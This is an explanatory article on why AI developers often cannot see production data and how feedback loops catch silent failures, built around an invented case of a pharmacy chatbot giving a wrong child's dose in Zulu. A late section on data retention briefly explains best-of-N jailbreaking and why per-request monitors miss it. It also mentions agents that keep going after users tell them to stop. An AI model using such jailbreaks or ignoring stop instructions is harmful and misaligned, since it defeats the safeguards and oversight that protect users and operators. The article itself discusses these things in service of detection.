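# Developers' access to production data and the detection of harmful AI failures after deployment

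## What is production data, and what does a feedback loop have to do?

A machine learning model is a program that has adjusted itself to fit a large collection of examples, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Banks use models to spot fraud, and many companies use large language models, which generate text, to answer customers. Developers can usually study the examples that went into a model, but once it is in use, they often cannot see the data it processes. Hospitals keep their scans to themselves, and shops do the same with customers' messages, often for good reasons of privacy and confidentiality. As a result, developers may be among the last to learn that a model is causing harm, even though they are best placed to fix it.

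### The data and the parties

Production data is the inputs a deployed system receives from real use, its outputs, and what happened as a result of them. In the standard vocabulary published by two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2022), the term covers only the inputs. The wider sense is more useful for finding failures, since an input alone rarely shows whether anything went wrong.

Training data and test data come before production data. According to the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data is used to fit the model's adjustable parameters, and testing data is used to check that the system performs as expected before it goes on the market. Synthetic data is made by altering existing examples or by having a model write new ones. It can stand in for production data that a developer is not allowed to see, but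 it carries the assumptions of whoever made it. *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical test questions in nine languages, gives some idea of how much this matters. It compared the same models' results on machine translations of English questions and on versions in which two medical experts had checked and corrected each question. For multiple-choice and similar questions in Zulu, the corrections changed measured accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Across the languages and datasets, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so a developer could not simply subtract a known error.

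In an invented example, a pharmacy chain in South Africa puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. The developer is the company that built the assistant's language model. The deployer is the pharmacy chain, which uses the model in its own service. The hosting provider is the cloud company that runs the model for the chain. The user is a mother who asks, in Zulu with a few English words, how much fever medicine to give her four-year-old. The child, who will swallow whatever dose the assistant names, is a person affected who is not a user. The assistant gives the mother the adult dose, though it gives the child's dose to customers who ask the same question in English.

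One organisation can hold several of these roles, for example by building a chatbot and also running it. The Act's term "provider" roughly means the developer, but it also covers a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The pharmacy chain may therefore be a provider as well as a deployer.

### From bug to harm

*On developers’ practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems* (Balayn, 2023), a doctoral dissertation based partly on interviews with developers, traces how a developer's choice can lead to harm. A bug is a flaw in how the system was built, such as a coding error or a poor choice of data. Some bugs cause a failure, which is an observable difference between what the system does and what it should do. Some failures create a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. Some hazards result in harm, which is actual damage to people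 or to what they value.

Balayn's example is a model that allocates welfare benefits. Its developer follows the routine practice of deleting every training record with a missing value. But the incomplete records come disproportionately from one part of the population, so deleting them removes almost everyone in that group from the data. The model then makes many more errors about that group. If no official checks the model's decisions, some people in the group lose money they were entitled to.

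Ordinary testing might well miss this bug. If the developer took the test data from the same cleaned file, it is missing the same people, and the test score looks fine. Such people still appear in production, because claimants still submit incomplete forms.

Balayn stresses that whether a failure becomes a hazard depends on how people use the system. A wrong answer about the pharmacy's opening hours is hardly hazardous. A wrong dose is hazardous at once, unless a pharmacist reads each reply before it goes out. A developer who knows the model well but knows nothing about how the pharmacy uses it cannot tell which failures to worry about. A search for failures would also miss hazards that don't come from a failure. Balayn mentions plans in Iran to enforce the hijab law with facial recognition, where a system that worked exactly as its owner wished would still do harm.

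Policymakers distinguish hazard from harm in much the same way. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI incident" for events that have led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property, communities or the environment, and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to one of these.

### Distribution shift and ground truth

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The mix of inputs can change, as when a pharmacy opens its assistant to Zulu speakers after testing it in English. The right answer to an unchanged input can also change, as when a regulator lowers a recommended dose. Some shift is almost unavoidable, because developers can seldom collect training data in real use. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot on WhatsApp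 in India, where messages from real users were often short, left out symptoms or the stage of pregnancy, and mixed languages.

A shift doesn't always mean a failure, though, and it is hard to tell when it does. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking, financial technology and online retail, for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. One team expected its model to give a positive prediction in about 5 percent of cases. If that rose to 20 percent, the team would know that something had gone wrong with either the population or the model, but not which. Sales campaigns and holidays also cause harmless shifts.

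To settle the matter, the team needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome used to judge an output. With a loan model, the team learns the ground truth when the borrower repays or defaults, perhaps years later. Sometimes acting on a prediction prevents the team from ever learning it. If a hospital intervenes because a patient is predicted to be readmitted soon, and the patient then stays well, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the care prevented the readmission. Some of the teams that Leest and colleagues met get around this by not intervening in a small share of cases and observing the outcomes. Others could not do this because of regulation or business risk.

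Often no later outcome shows whether a language model's answer was right, so the ground truth has to come from an expert who reads the answer. Experts are scarce, and they disagree. Jha and colleagues had three maternal-health experts rate 59 of the chatbot's answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of experts reached 0.45 on correctness and only 0.14 on the quality of communication. ISO/IEC also warns that a label people treat as ground truth need not match the real world.

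### Why nothing crashes

The mother gets a prompt reply in fluent Zulu. The web server marks it "200 OK", the standard code for a request handled without error, whether or not the content is true. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, separates loud failures, such as crashes and timeouts, from silent ones that return this code and pass every standard health check. Loud failures set off alarms, so engineers fix them. A team that watches error codes, response times and uptime would see nothing unusual at the pharmacy.

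A team that does check answers can still miss the problem if it looks only at the average. Suppose 2 percent of conversations are in Zulu, and 20 percent of those contain a wrong answer, compared with 1 percent of all other conversations. The prevalence of wrong answers, meaning the share of all interactions in which they occur, is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20, or about 1.4 percent. Without the language problem it would be 1 percent, and few people would investigate so small a difference.

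In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents and counted 53 percent as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. In one real case from the paper, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. No such policy existed, and a tribunal held the airline liable. The percentage is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because it comes from one researcher and a small sample. The sample excludes failures that nobody discovered, which biases the figure downward. It is also biased upward, because crashes that engineers fix quickly seldom reach a court or a regulator.

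*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested whether a language model's wrong answers can be detected from the answers themselves, using a model that runs on users' own devices. No signal that took little computation to get from a single reply scored above 0.68 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking whether the model's answers were consistent worked far better, cutting confident fabrications from 75 percent to 3 percent, but it required extra computation. This check would do little for the pharmacy if the assistant gives the adult dose every time, because those answers would be consistent.

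Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using other software, add a further difficulty because they can fail by stopping before the task is finished, which leaves no unsafe action for a monitor to catch. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that most of the failures in its collection were omissions of this kind.

### The steps of a feedback loop

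A feedback loop carries evidence of a failure in use to someone who can diagnose it, correct it and check the correction. It has seven steps: record the failure, notice it, judge it against ground truth, reproduce it, find its cause, correct it, and confirm the correction in use. Different organisations may hold the data for different steps, and a gap at any step can stop the rest.

A feedback loop first needs a record of the mother's message and the assistant's reply, with the time and the model version. Suppose the pharmacy chain keeps conversations for thirty days and the developer receives none of them. If the chain also kept nothing, the only evidence would be whatever the mother saved on her phone. But the record contains a child's medical details, which is a good reason to delete it soon or never let it leave the chain.

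Someone then has to notice this conversation among thousands, which takes a signal such as a complaint, a breakdown of results by language, or a person who reads the replies. Here the mother rings her local branch because the child is ill, and a pharmacist passes the call on. One practitioner described relying on people in a similar way, telling Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which covers eight weeks of incident reports from a single agent system, likewise found that the best detector was a human reading the output. For this failure, the human must be able to read Zulu. Without any signal, the assistant goes on giving adult doses until an injury exposes the error.

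A complaint does not prove an error, so the chain must next check the reply against ground truth. For this it needs the medicine's approved leaflet and a pharmacist who can compare it with the Zulu text. Without them, it cannot tell a wrong dose from a misunderstanding. It could use a model judge, a language model that labels conversations in place of a person, but the judge needs ground truth too. An early version of the judge that Jha and colleagues used agreed with experts only 68.3 percent of the time, partly because it marked India-specific guidelines as mistakes. It improved substantially once the team gave it the relevant guideline passages.

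The chain reports the problem to the developer, whose engineers try to reproduce it. They need the exact wording and, ideally, the trace, a record of the steps in the run, including any documents the software looked up. Suppose they get only the summary "wrong dose for a child, in Zulu". An engineer types a tidy Zulu sentence into the model, gets the correct dose and closes the ticket. Privacy measures can also keep engineers from reproducing the problem. If the chain strips out ages before it shares the conversation, it protects the family but removes the one detail the failure depends on.

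Finding the cause requires seeing every component and any recent changes to it. Weak performance in Zulu is an obvious possible cause, but how likely it is depends on the model. Across the 14 models in *HealMed*, average accuracy on multiple-choice and similar questions was 28.9 percentage points lower in Zulu than in English. The five proprietary models, however, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the group of Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the better-resourced languages. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) also reports an overall language gap in every model it covers except OpenAI's o3.

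In the invented case, the trace shows that the fault lies in the chain's own software, which translates each question into English to search a library of leaflets. The translation dropped the child's age, so the search returned the adult leaflet, and the model correctly copied the dose from it. Without the trace, a developer might spend months improving the model's Zulu without fixing the bug. Tracing such faults is slow even within one organisation. A team in the study by Leest and colleagues took two weeks to trace a rise in false alarms to a changed setting several stages earlier in the system.

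To correct the fault, someone needs control of the faulty component and enough examples of the failure to design a repair that covers more than one sentence. Only the chain can change its search, and it decides to search in the customer's original language, as the Indian chatbot does. Corrections can also cause new failures. Jha and colleagues added a safety layer that answered urgent messages with expert-written replies. Those replies existed only in English, so the system's score for answering in the user's language got worse.

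The last step is therefore to confirm that the repair works in use. This requires new production data and new ground truth, in this case a sample of Zulu conversations from after the change, with a pharmacist's verdict on each. Rerunning the old examples is worth doing, but it checks only whether the assistant now handles those examples correctly. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a system in which thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks kept 87 percent of known incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones. Without a fresh sample, the chain may not be able to tell whether complaints fell because the repair worked or because Zulu-speaking customers stopped using the assistant.

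## Why do developers build models without production data?

A system has no production data before release because nobody has used it yet. The nearest equivalent is a record of how people handled the same task before. The pharmacy chain may hold years of customers' messages to its pharmacists and the replies. A developer could learn from these how many customers write in Zulu and how they mention a child's age. Many developers lack even that kind of record, although a system's behaviour in development need not persist in use (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, 2026).

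### The product does not exist yet

Some teams train a model before anyone has decided what product it will be part of. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, only six of which were big technology companies. Thirteen of the organisations started with a model and later built a product around it, another 13 started with a product, and two worked on both at once.

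An eight-person model-first team building a health product for a government client took its data from public sources. According to one member, there wasn't always a specification of what data existed, what data would come later, or what the model should do. Such a team can't ask for the right records because it doesn't yet know whose records they would be. Starting from a product solves only part of the problem, since a shop that adds a chatbot to its website has years of sales figures but none of the questions customers will type.

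A developer who can collect data still has to know what to collect. *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports on ten interviews about software whose failure could cause serious harm, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. One interviewee had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and wondered what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Three blamed an unclear design domain, meaning that nobody had defined the conditions in which the system should work. These complaints are about specifying data rather than getting access to it, but developers need to know which conditions matter before they can tell whether a dataset lacks them.

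The problem is much greater for general-purpose language models, because a company that trains one can't collect production data from products its customers haven't thought of yet. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were in use or in a pilot during 2025, through 20 case studies and a survey that covered 86 such systems. The surveyed agents were used in 26 fields, with one in the paint industry. In 14 of the 20 case studies, the team used an existing model without training it further.

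### The data belongs to a client

In the study by Nahar and colleagues, one client company brought in four data scientists from another firm to build a quality-control model for a production process. The client chose the confidential data it gave them for training, and one of the data scientists said, "I had no say on that." Both data scientists interviewed struggled to persuade the client that a model needs fresh data after the first delivery. Clients and product teams often think of data as something to hand over once.

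Other participants also had trouble getting data. One received a spreadsheet with 50 rows to build a model from. When another organisation owned the data, privacy and security concerns led to long negotiations and sometimes to expensive conditions, such as a ban on cloud computing.

These interviews predate the current generation of language models, but confidentiality has hardly become less of an issue. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69 percent of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, and only 34.5 percent retrieved lasting public data. At most 29 people answered that question, and the researchers' own professional networks are probably overrepresented, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. Still, they suggest that public sources would be a poor guide to what these agents process.

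The people who build an agent may be able to see the confidential data it uses. For example, a bank's own engineers may well build the bank's agent. The company that trained the underlying model can face more limits on how it uses that data. One healthcare team's contracts barred its model provider from training on its users' data, which keeps those records out of the provider's next model even if the provider stores or looks at them.

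Sometimes engineers can't read production data even when it is on their company's own servers. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), a study of teams at Microsoft, describes "no-eyes debugging", in which developers try to understand a feature's behaviour without seeing commercial customers' prompts or the model's responses. One participant called this a huge challenge but accepted that the company had to be careful with customers' data. Such a team will plan the feature's next version from usage statistics.

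### Data protection law limits reuse

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, and two of its principles directly affect model building. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to specify why it is collecting personal data and forbids later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation allows the organisation to use only the personal data it needs for the purpose. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) explains that these principles constrain both the reuse of data and the choice of details that a model takes into account.

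South Africa has its own data protection law, but suppose the GDPR applied to the pharmacy chain. The chain collected the mother's message to answer her. Passing it to the developer to train a model for other companies would be a new purpose. The chain would have to show that this purpose is compatible with the first or find another legal basis, such as her consent, and the rules for health data are stricter still. The chain could more easily defend using the message to check its own assistant for dangerous answers, because that is much closer to the original purpose.

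Data minimisation then limits what goes into the file. Dropping the mother's name and keeping the child's age is an easy choice only because the dosing failure is already known. Before anyone has found a failure, it is hard to tell which details are needed to find it.

The law allows organisations to reuse personal data under conditions they can often meet. The GDPR does not apply to data from which nobody could reasonably identify a person, but a free-text message about a sick child is difficult to anonymise without making it less useful. The AI Act requires representative training and testing data for high-risk systems, so a developer may have to include a group in its data while limiting what it does with that group's records.

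Practitioners disagree about how much the GDPR affects their work. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, most of them at start-ups and other small organisations. Eight said that privacy laws had not substantively affected their work, but three of those eight said they complied by not collecting personally identifiable data. The laws may have affected these three more than they thought, since a company can't train a model on data it never collects.

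Wang and Groth heard much more concern when they interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU in 2025. Most were driven by audits, legal obligations and the fear of fines. One, who thought a large fine could bankrupt the company, said "we are extra careful". Part of the difference surely comes from the samples, because Wang and Groth deliberately recruited people with compliance experience. Neither study can show how often the law keeps useful records from a developer.

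The later interviews show that teams are often unsure what the law requires. At one company, the technical staff thought the lawyers were reviewing the data procedures, while the lawyers thought the technical staff controlled them. Such confusion can make teams too cautious or not cautious enough. Several interviewees said they would block a dataset of unclear origin until someone had established its legal basis, but another admitted that a team might try one out "just to see if it helps".

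### The people who build the model don't run it

In most of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, one team built the model and another collected, owned and understood the data. One participant asked the warehouse team at their own company for data, but the team refused because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure.

The record of where data came from and how it was changed also gets lost as the data passes between teams. A data scientist at a bank joked to Wang and Groth that tracing a dataset from its source to the final model would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Infrastructure teams usually manage access permissions, so some people can see more than they should while others wait for access they need.

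This separation still matters after the first release, when production data exists and the developer begins work on a second version. Only 11 of the 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied collected any telemetry, meaning measurements that software automatically sends back while in use. The product or operations team owned this telemetry, and the model's builders could not always see it.

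With language models, one company often builds the model and another runs the product that uses it. The agents in 17 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues relied on closed models, which the model developers do not release for others to run. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) likewise found that most of the 19 practitioners they interviewed in early 2025 were building products on someone else's models.

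Suppliers may also withhold information from the companies that use their models. An engineer working on automated driving told Heyn and colleagues that a model was a black box to the team because its supplier did not want to disclose the details. In such cases, the two companies need each other's help to trace a failure on the road to its cause inside the model.

### Collection and labelling cost too much

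Before a model can learn from records of real use, someone usually has to store them, clean them and, in many cases, pay experts to label them. Nearly every organisation that Hopkins and Booth spoke to struggled to collect enough of the right data. A shopping start-up tried to recommend products from more brands, but kept to a small set of familiar ones because the additional brands' messy records were too expensive to clean. A pet-care start-up could afford to store every version of its data and models only because Google had awarded it cloud credits.

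Paying for labels doesn't always produce good ones either. A participant in the study by Nahar and colleagues gave several labelling companies the same specification, and their labels differed widely because the specification was not clear enough.

Language models have removed some of this expense, since a team can now start from a model that is already trained. But the team still needs examples to test its product on, and those can be just as hard to get. Pan and colleagues report that teams in regulated fields, where public data is lacking, spent months collecting and labelling their own. The same teams tended to consider the cost of running even the most capable models negligible compared with the pay of doctors or senior engineers. If so, cheaper computing will do little to increase the supply of expert labels.

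### What developers use instead

Public datasets are an obvious place to start, because developers can inspect them freely and compare their results with other people's. But in the study by Nahar and colleagues, teams that used them had little influence over their quality and spent a lot of effort cleaning them. Ready-made tests are also limited. A public medical exam, for example, doesn't include a pharmacy's leaflets or reflect how its customers spell. Some of the practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues used public leaderboards to choose a model, but none ran a comprehensive set of standard tests on the finished product, and one described such tests as "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

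Scraped data, which developers copy from websites, contains far more varied language, but it leaves out most private exchanges and seldom includes the outcome. A parenting forum may include a question about fever medicine but not what happened to the child. Developers may also not know where a scraped or purchased dataset came from. One engineer told Wang and Groth that a dataset with an untrustworthy source "becomes a time bomb". The GDPR still covers personal information after it is posted on a public website.

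Synthetic data is attractive when no real examples exist. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) is about software that chooses which language model should answer each question. Three researchers with PhD-level expertise tried to list the kinds of task users might bring, but could not produce a varied enough list even in their own fields. Language models quickly produced one and also wrote candidate questions and answers, from which the researchers checked and selected 2,235 pairs by hand. Results on the purely synthetic data and the hand-checked data were nearly the same.

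The close match is weaker support for synthetic data than it may seem, because models wrote the questions and a model judge marked the answers in both sets. The match shows that hand-checking made little difference to the results, but it can't show that either set resembles what users would ask.

The same gap appears in healthcare. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) presents thirteen applications for clinical messages in channels or languages where no labelled real data was available. Almost all were tested only on other synthetic messages, so their performance on real ones is still unproven. *STELLAR-E* (2026) compares its synthetic tests with existing benchmarks, which are also substitutes for production data, and reports that the tests were as effective as benchmarks of medium difficulty in English and Italian.

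A sample from the client is very valuable because it is real, but a small sample can miss rare failures. Suppose again that 2 percent of the pharmacy's messages are in Zulu. A random sample of 50 messages then has about a 36 percent chance of containing no Zulu. If the model fails on a fifth of the Zulu messages, the failure occurs in 0.4 percent of all messages, and the developer would need a random sample of about 750 to have a 95 percent chance of including even one. Clients also may not sample at random, and may instead send the tidiest records or only last month's.

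A pilot run lets a limited group of real users try the system. Seven of the people interviewed by Hopkins and Booth described such beta tests, and one compared them to the clinical trials their company ran with veterinarians. User feedback costs much less than thorough in-house testing and gives some idea of which errors matter to people, but each mistake reduces users' trust. A pilot also misses people who would never volunteer for one, problems that appear only in another season, and, for the reason shown in the arithmetic above, most rare failures.

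Many companies begin with their own staff. Just over half of the deployed agents surveyed by Pan and colleagues mainly served employees, and interviewees said that mistakes do less damage inside the company, where someone can step in. Employees' use is production data if they are the intended users, but they are a poor stand-in for customers. For example, a pharmacist who tries the assistant will probably give the child's age and weight in the standard form, because pharmacists know that the dose depends on them.

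Developers' own trials have the same limitation. Twelve of the 19 practitioners in the study by van der Maden and colleagues began with "vibe checks", typing in prompts and judging the replies by feel. These checks are quick and often useful, but they cover only what the developer thinks of trying. Developers can also misread what they see. A practitioner who worked on voice control for cars recalled sessions in which the technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted.

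### Which restrictions are necessary?

Of the reasons above, only data protection law is strictly a legal barrier, and an organisation can often meet its conditions. A confidentiality agreement binds those who sign it, but the parties negotiated its terms and could have allowed for a test sample. Training the model before defining the product and handing over a single snapshot of data are both choices, and the manager of the warehouse team could have changed its priorities. Cost can be a constraint or a choice, since a start-up may be unable to pay for labels that a large company has decided not to buy.

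The interviews by Hopkins and Booth are some evidence that privacy law is not the main obstacle. Almost all of the interviewees' organisations were short of suitable data, yet about half of the interviewees said that privacy laws had made no substantive difference to them. The sample is small and predates the spread of language models, which take in free text and so are much more likely to receive personal details.

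There are still good reasons for the restrictions. People tell a pharmacy about pregnancies, infections and addictions to get help, not to improve a product. If they believed that engineers at another company would read their messages, some would leave out embarrassing details and others would not ask at all, which would be bad for their health and would also distort the data. Clients also have reason to restrict access, because a supplier that learns from one company's records may also work for its competitors.

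Data is also hard to take back. An engineer interviewed by Wang and Groth asked how a team could remove someone from a model already trained on that person's records, given that retraining may be too expensive or not feasible. Internal rules offer limited protection once a company has the data, because teams under deadline pressure have sometimes given broad access against their own policies. Restrictions can also improve the engineering. The best-resourced company in the study by Hopkins and Booth spent more than six months adapting to the GDPR, and its interviewee said the company understood and handled its data much better as a result.

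These arguments are strongest against collecting everything and training on it. They are weaker against letting a few named people read several hundred relevant messages to check whether a medical assistant is safe, because the exposure is small and the people who wrote the messages are among those the check would protect. *What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?* (2021) describes two more limited arrangements. In one, engineers see only highly aggregated views of the data. In the other, they may open particular records for a specific reason, such as when a customer gives permission to investigate an error, and the system logs each access for later audit. An aggregated view could show the pharmacy's developer that 2 percent of messages are in Zulu, which is reason enough to test in Zulu before release, but someone would have to read the messages to find out how parents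 actually write a child's age.

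## What can each party see once a model is in use?

What each organisation can see of a model's production data depends on the route a message takes. The mother who asked about fever medicine could have typed her question into a chatbot run by the model's developer. If she used the pharmacy's website, her question might reach the developer through its business interface, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. A contract might forbid the developer to keep the question. It might instead go to a cloud company that hosts the model, or to a copy that the pharmacy chain has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

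### Storage, reading and training

Whether a company stores a message, whether its staff may read it, and whether it trains models on it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A company can store messages that no employee may open, and it can let employees read messages that it will never use for training. A company that promises no employee will read a message may still scan it with software.

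None of the three guarantees that anyone will find a failure. A company can even train on a conversation without noticing that the dose in it was wrong.

The table compares the five routes, using terms that three companies had published by late 2026. The terms for a consumer app come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, those for a business interface from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, those for zero data retention from OpenAI's developer documentation, and those for a cloud service from AWS's *Data retention*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and its Bedrock service runs models from many developers. These terms are promises to customers, which are weaker evidence of what the companies do than an outside audit would be.

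| Route | What the developer or host records | Who may read it | For how long | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's consumer app | Conversations, feedback and safety scores | Safety staff enforcing the usage policy; employees, if the user shares a chat as feedback | Until 30 days after the user deletes a chat; up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 2 years if software flags it | Chat history, policy enforcement, and training if the user agrees |
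| Anthropic's business interface, strongest models | Prompts and replies | A small set of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | 30 days, or longer after a flag | Detecting misuse |
| Zero data retention at OpenAI | Limited safety signals, but no prompts or replies | Nobody at OpenAI, except reviewers of images flagged as possible child abuse | No storage of text after the reply, with exceptions for some features | Detecting misuse |
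| Amazon Bedrock, run by AWS | Everything sent to Claude Fable 5 and its successors; nothing sent to older Claude models | AWS reviewers, but not Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Detecting misuse |
| Downloaded open weights | Whatever the deployer chooses to log | Whoever the deployer allows | The deployer decides | The deployer decides |

On every route except the first, the pharmacy chain can also keep its own record. A zero data retention contract limits what the developer may store, but the chain can still log every conversation on its own servers.

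### The developer's own app

With a consumer app, the developer is also the deployer, so one company holds both the conversation and the model, but its engineers can't simply look up what went wrong. By default, Anthropic bars employees from reading consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, unless users agree to share them when giving feedback or designated safety staff need to review them to enforce the usage policy. If a mother asks about a sick child, which breaks no policy, and doesn't report the answer, probably nobody at the company will read it. In 2025, privacy controls limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could examine while they investigated a fall in the quality of Claude's answers.

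Anthropic changed its terms for training the same year. It had not previously trained on consumer conversations by default. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*, the exceptions were material that users submitted themselves and flagged conversations, which the company could use to improve its safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked consumer users to choose whether the company could train on their conversations. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to choose, and after that they could not continue using Claude until they did.

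If users agreed, Anthropic could keep their new and resumed conversations for five years. If they refused, its existing 30-day period still applied. That period starts when the user deletes a conversation, so one the user keeps can remain in the app for much longer. The company said it made the change to improve its models and strengthen its safeguards against abuse such as scams. Business customers kept their existing terms.

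Users who change their minds can stop Anthropic from training on their conversations in future, but the company does not remove their data from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress. It keeps the training copies in a de-identified form, which protects users but may make it harder to match a conversation to a later complaint. The conversations it is allowed to train on could also be unrepresentative, because people with embarrassing medical questions may be more likely to refuse permission or to use incognito mode, which Anthropic excludes from training.

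### The business interface

OpenAI has not trained on data from its business interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can contain prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI can keep the logs for longer if the law requires it, or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features also need to store data. For example, OpenAI keeps an uploaded file until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer set.

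Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a similar 30-day limit for ordinary requests. If the company's classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. However, Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes conversation content as "not retained by default", except for the strongest models. The two descriptions seem to conflict, so a pharmacy that needs to know should get the answer in its contract.

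These logs are meant to catch customers who break the rules, so they are poorly suited to finding honest mistakes. The record of a wrong dose may be deleted after 30 days without anyone having checked it. If the mother in the earlier example complains after six weeks, the developer has probably deleted its copy, although it could have kept a fraudster's conversation for two years. The pharmacy chain also deletes its conversations after 30 days, so by then neither company could reproduce the failure from the original words.

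### The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can require a company to keep data that it would delete under its own terms. In a copyright case in New York, *The New York Times* and other publishers argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence that the chatbot had reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of conversations that users had deleted.

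The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as the business interface. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. In October, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI returned to its ordinary deletion schedule, but it had to keep the logs already saved under the order and keep preserving new logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

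The order required OpenAI to keep conversations for longer. It did not authorise the company to train on them, nor did it call for engineers to search them for failures. Users therefore lost some privacy with no obvious gain in safety. Customers with zero data retention had no stored conversations to preserve, which is a practical argument for such contracts.

### Zero data retention and its limits

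Developers can still keep some data under zero data retention. OpenAI must approve each customer for the arrangement, and the customer then becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. Some features still store data when the setting is on. OpenAI also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for human review. Under its own version, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the text of flagged conversations for up to two years.

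Customers with a zero data retention agreement can also accidentally use features it doesn't cover. Anthropic's batch processing, which handles many requests together, stores data for 29 days, and the company doesn't block these customers from using it. An engineer at the pharmacy chain who switched to batches to analyse old messages could therefore put them into storage without meaning to.

Medical conversations can be protected without deleting them immediately. For customers who handle health information covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Anthropic recommends a separate arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells them they do not need zero data retention as well. This arrangement can leave a record to investigate, which may be very useful if the system gives medical advice.

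In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, and the company added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A monitor that checks each request separately and then discards it could easily miss the pattern. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

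OpenAI agreed that some risks appear only across several interactions, but decided to keep offering zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations that remain on the customer's infrastructure or that OpenAI stores encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but do not see the conversation. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI.

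OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. It may then keep encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires a review. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep flagged content that its staff can read.

Anthropic revised its policy after business customers objected, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported in September. The new arrangement, announced in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn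 2026 and offered eligible customers zero data retention in the meantime. On Bedrock, this temporary exception ends on December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Both systems could detect a coordinated attack while exposing much less text to the developer's staff. They may also help with some failures of the model itself, since OpenAI mentions agents that continue after a user tells them to stop, and Anthropic mentions agents that misbehave on their own. But neither company describes checking whether ordinary answers are correct. Even if the software flagged the wrong dose, OpenAI's engineers could not reproduce the error from an alert that gives only a category and a severity. They would need the pharmacy to send them the conversation.

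### A third-party cloud

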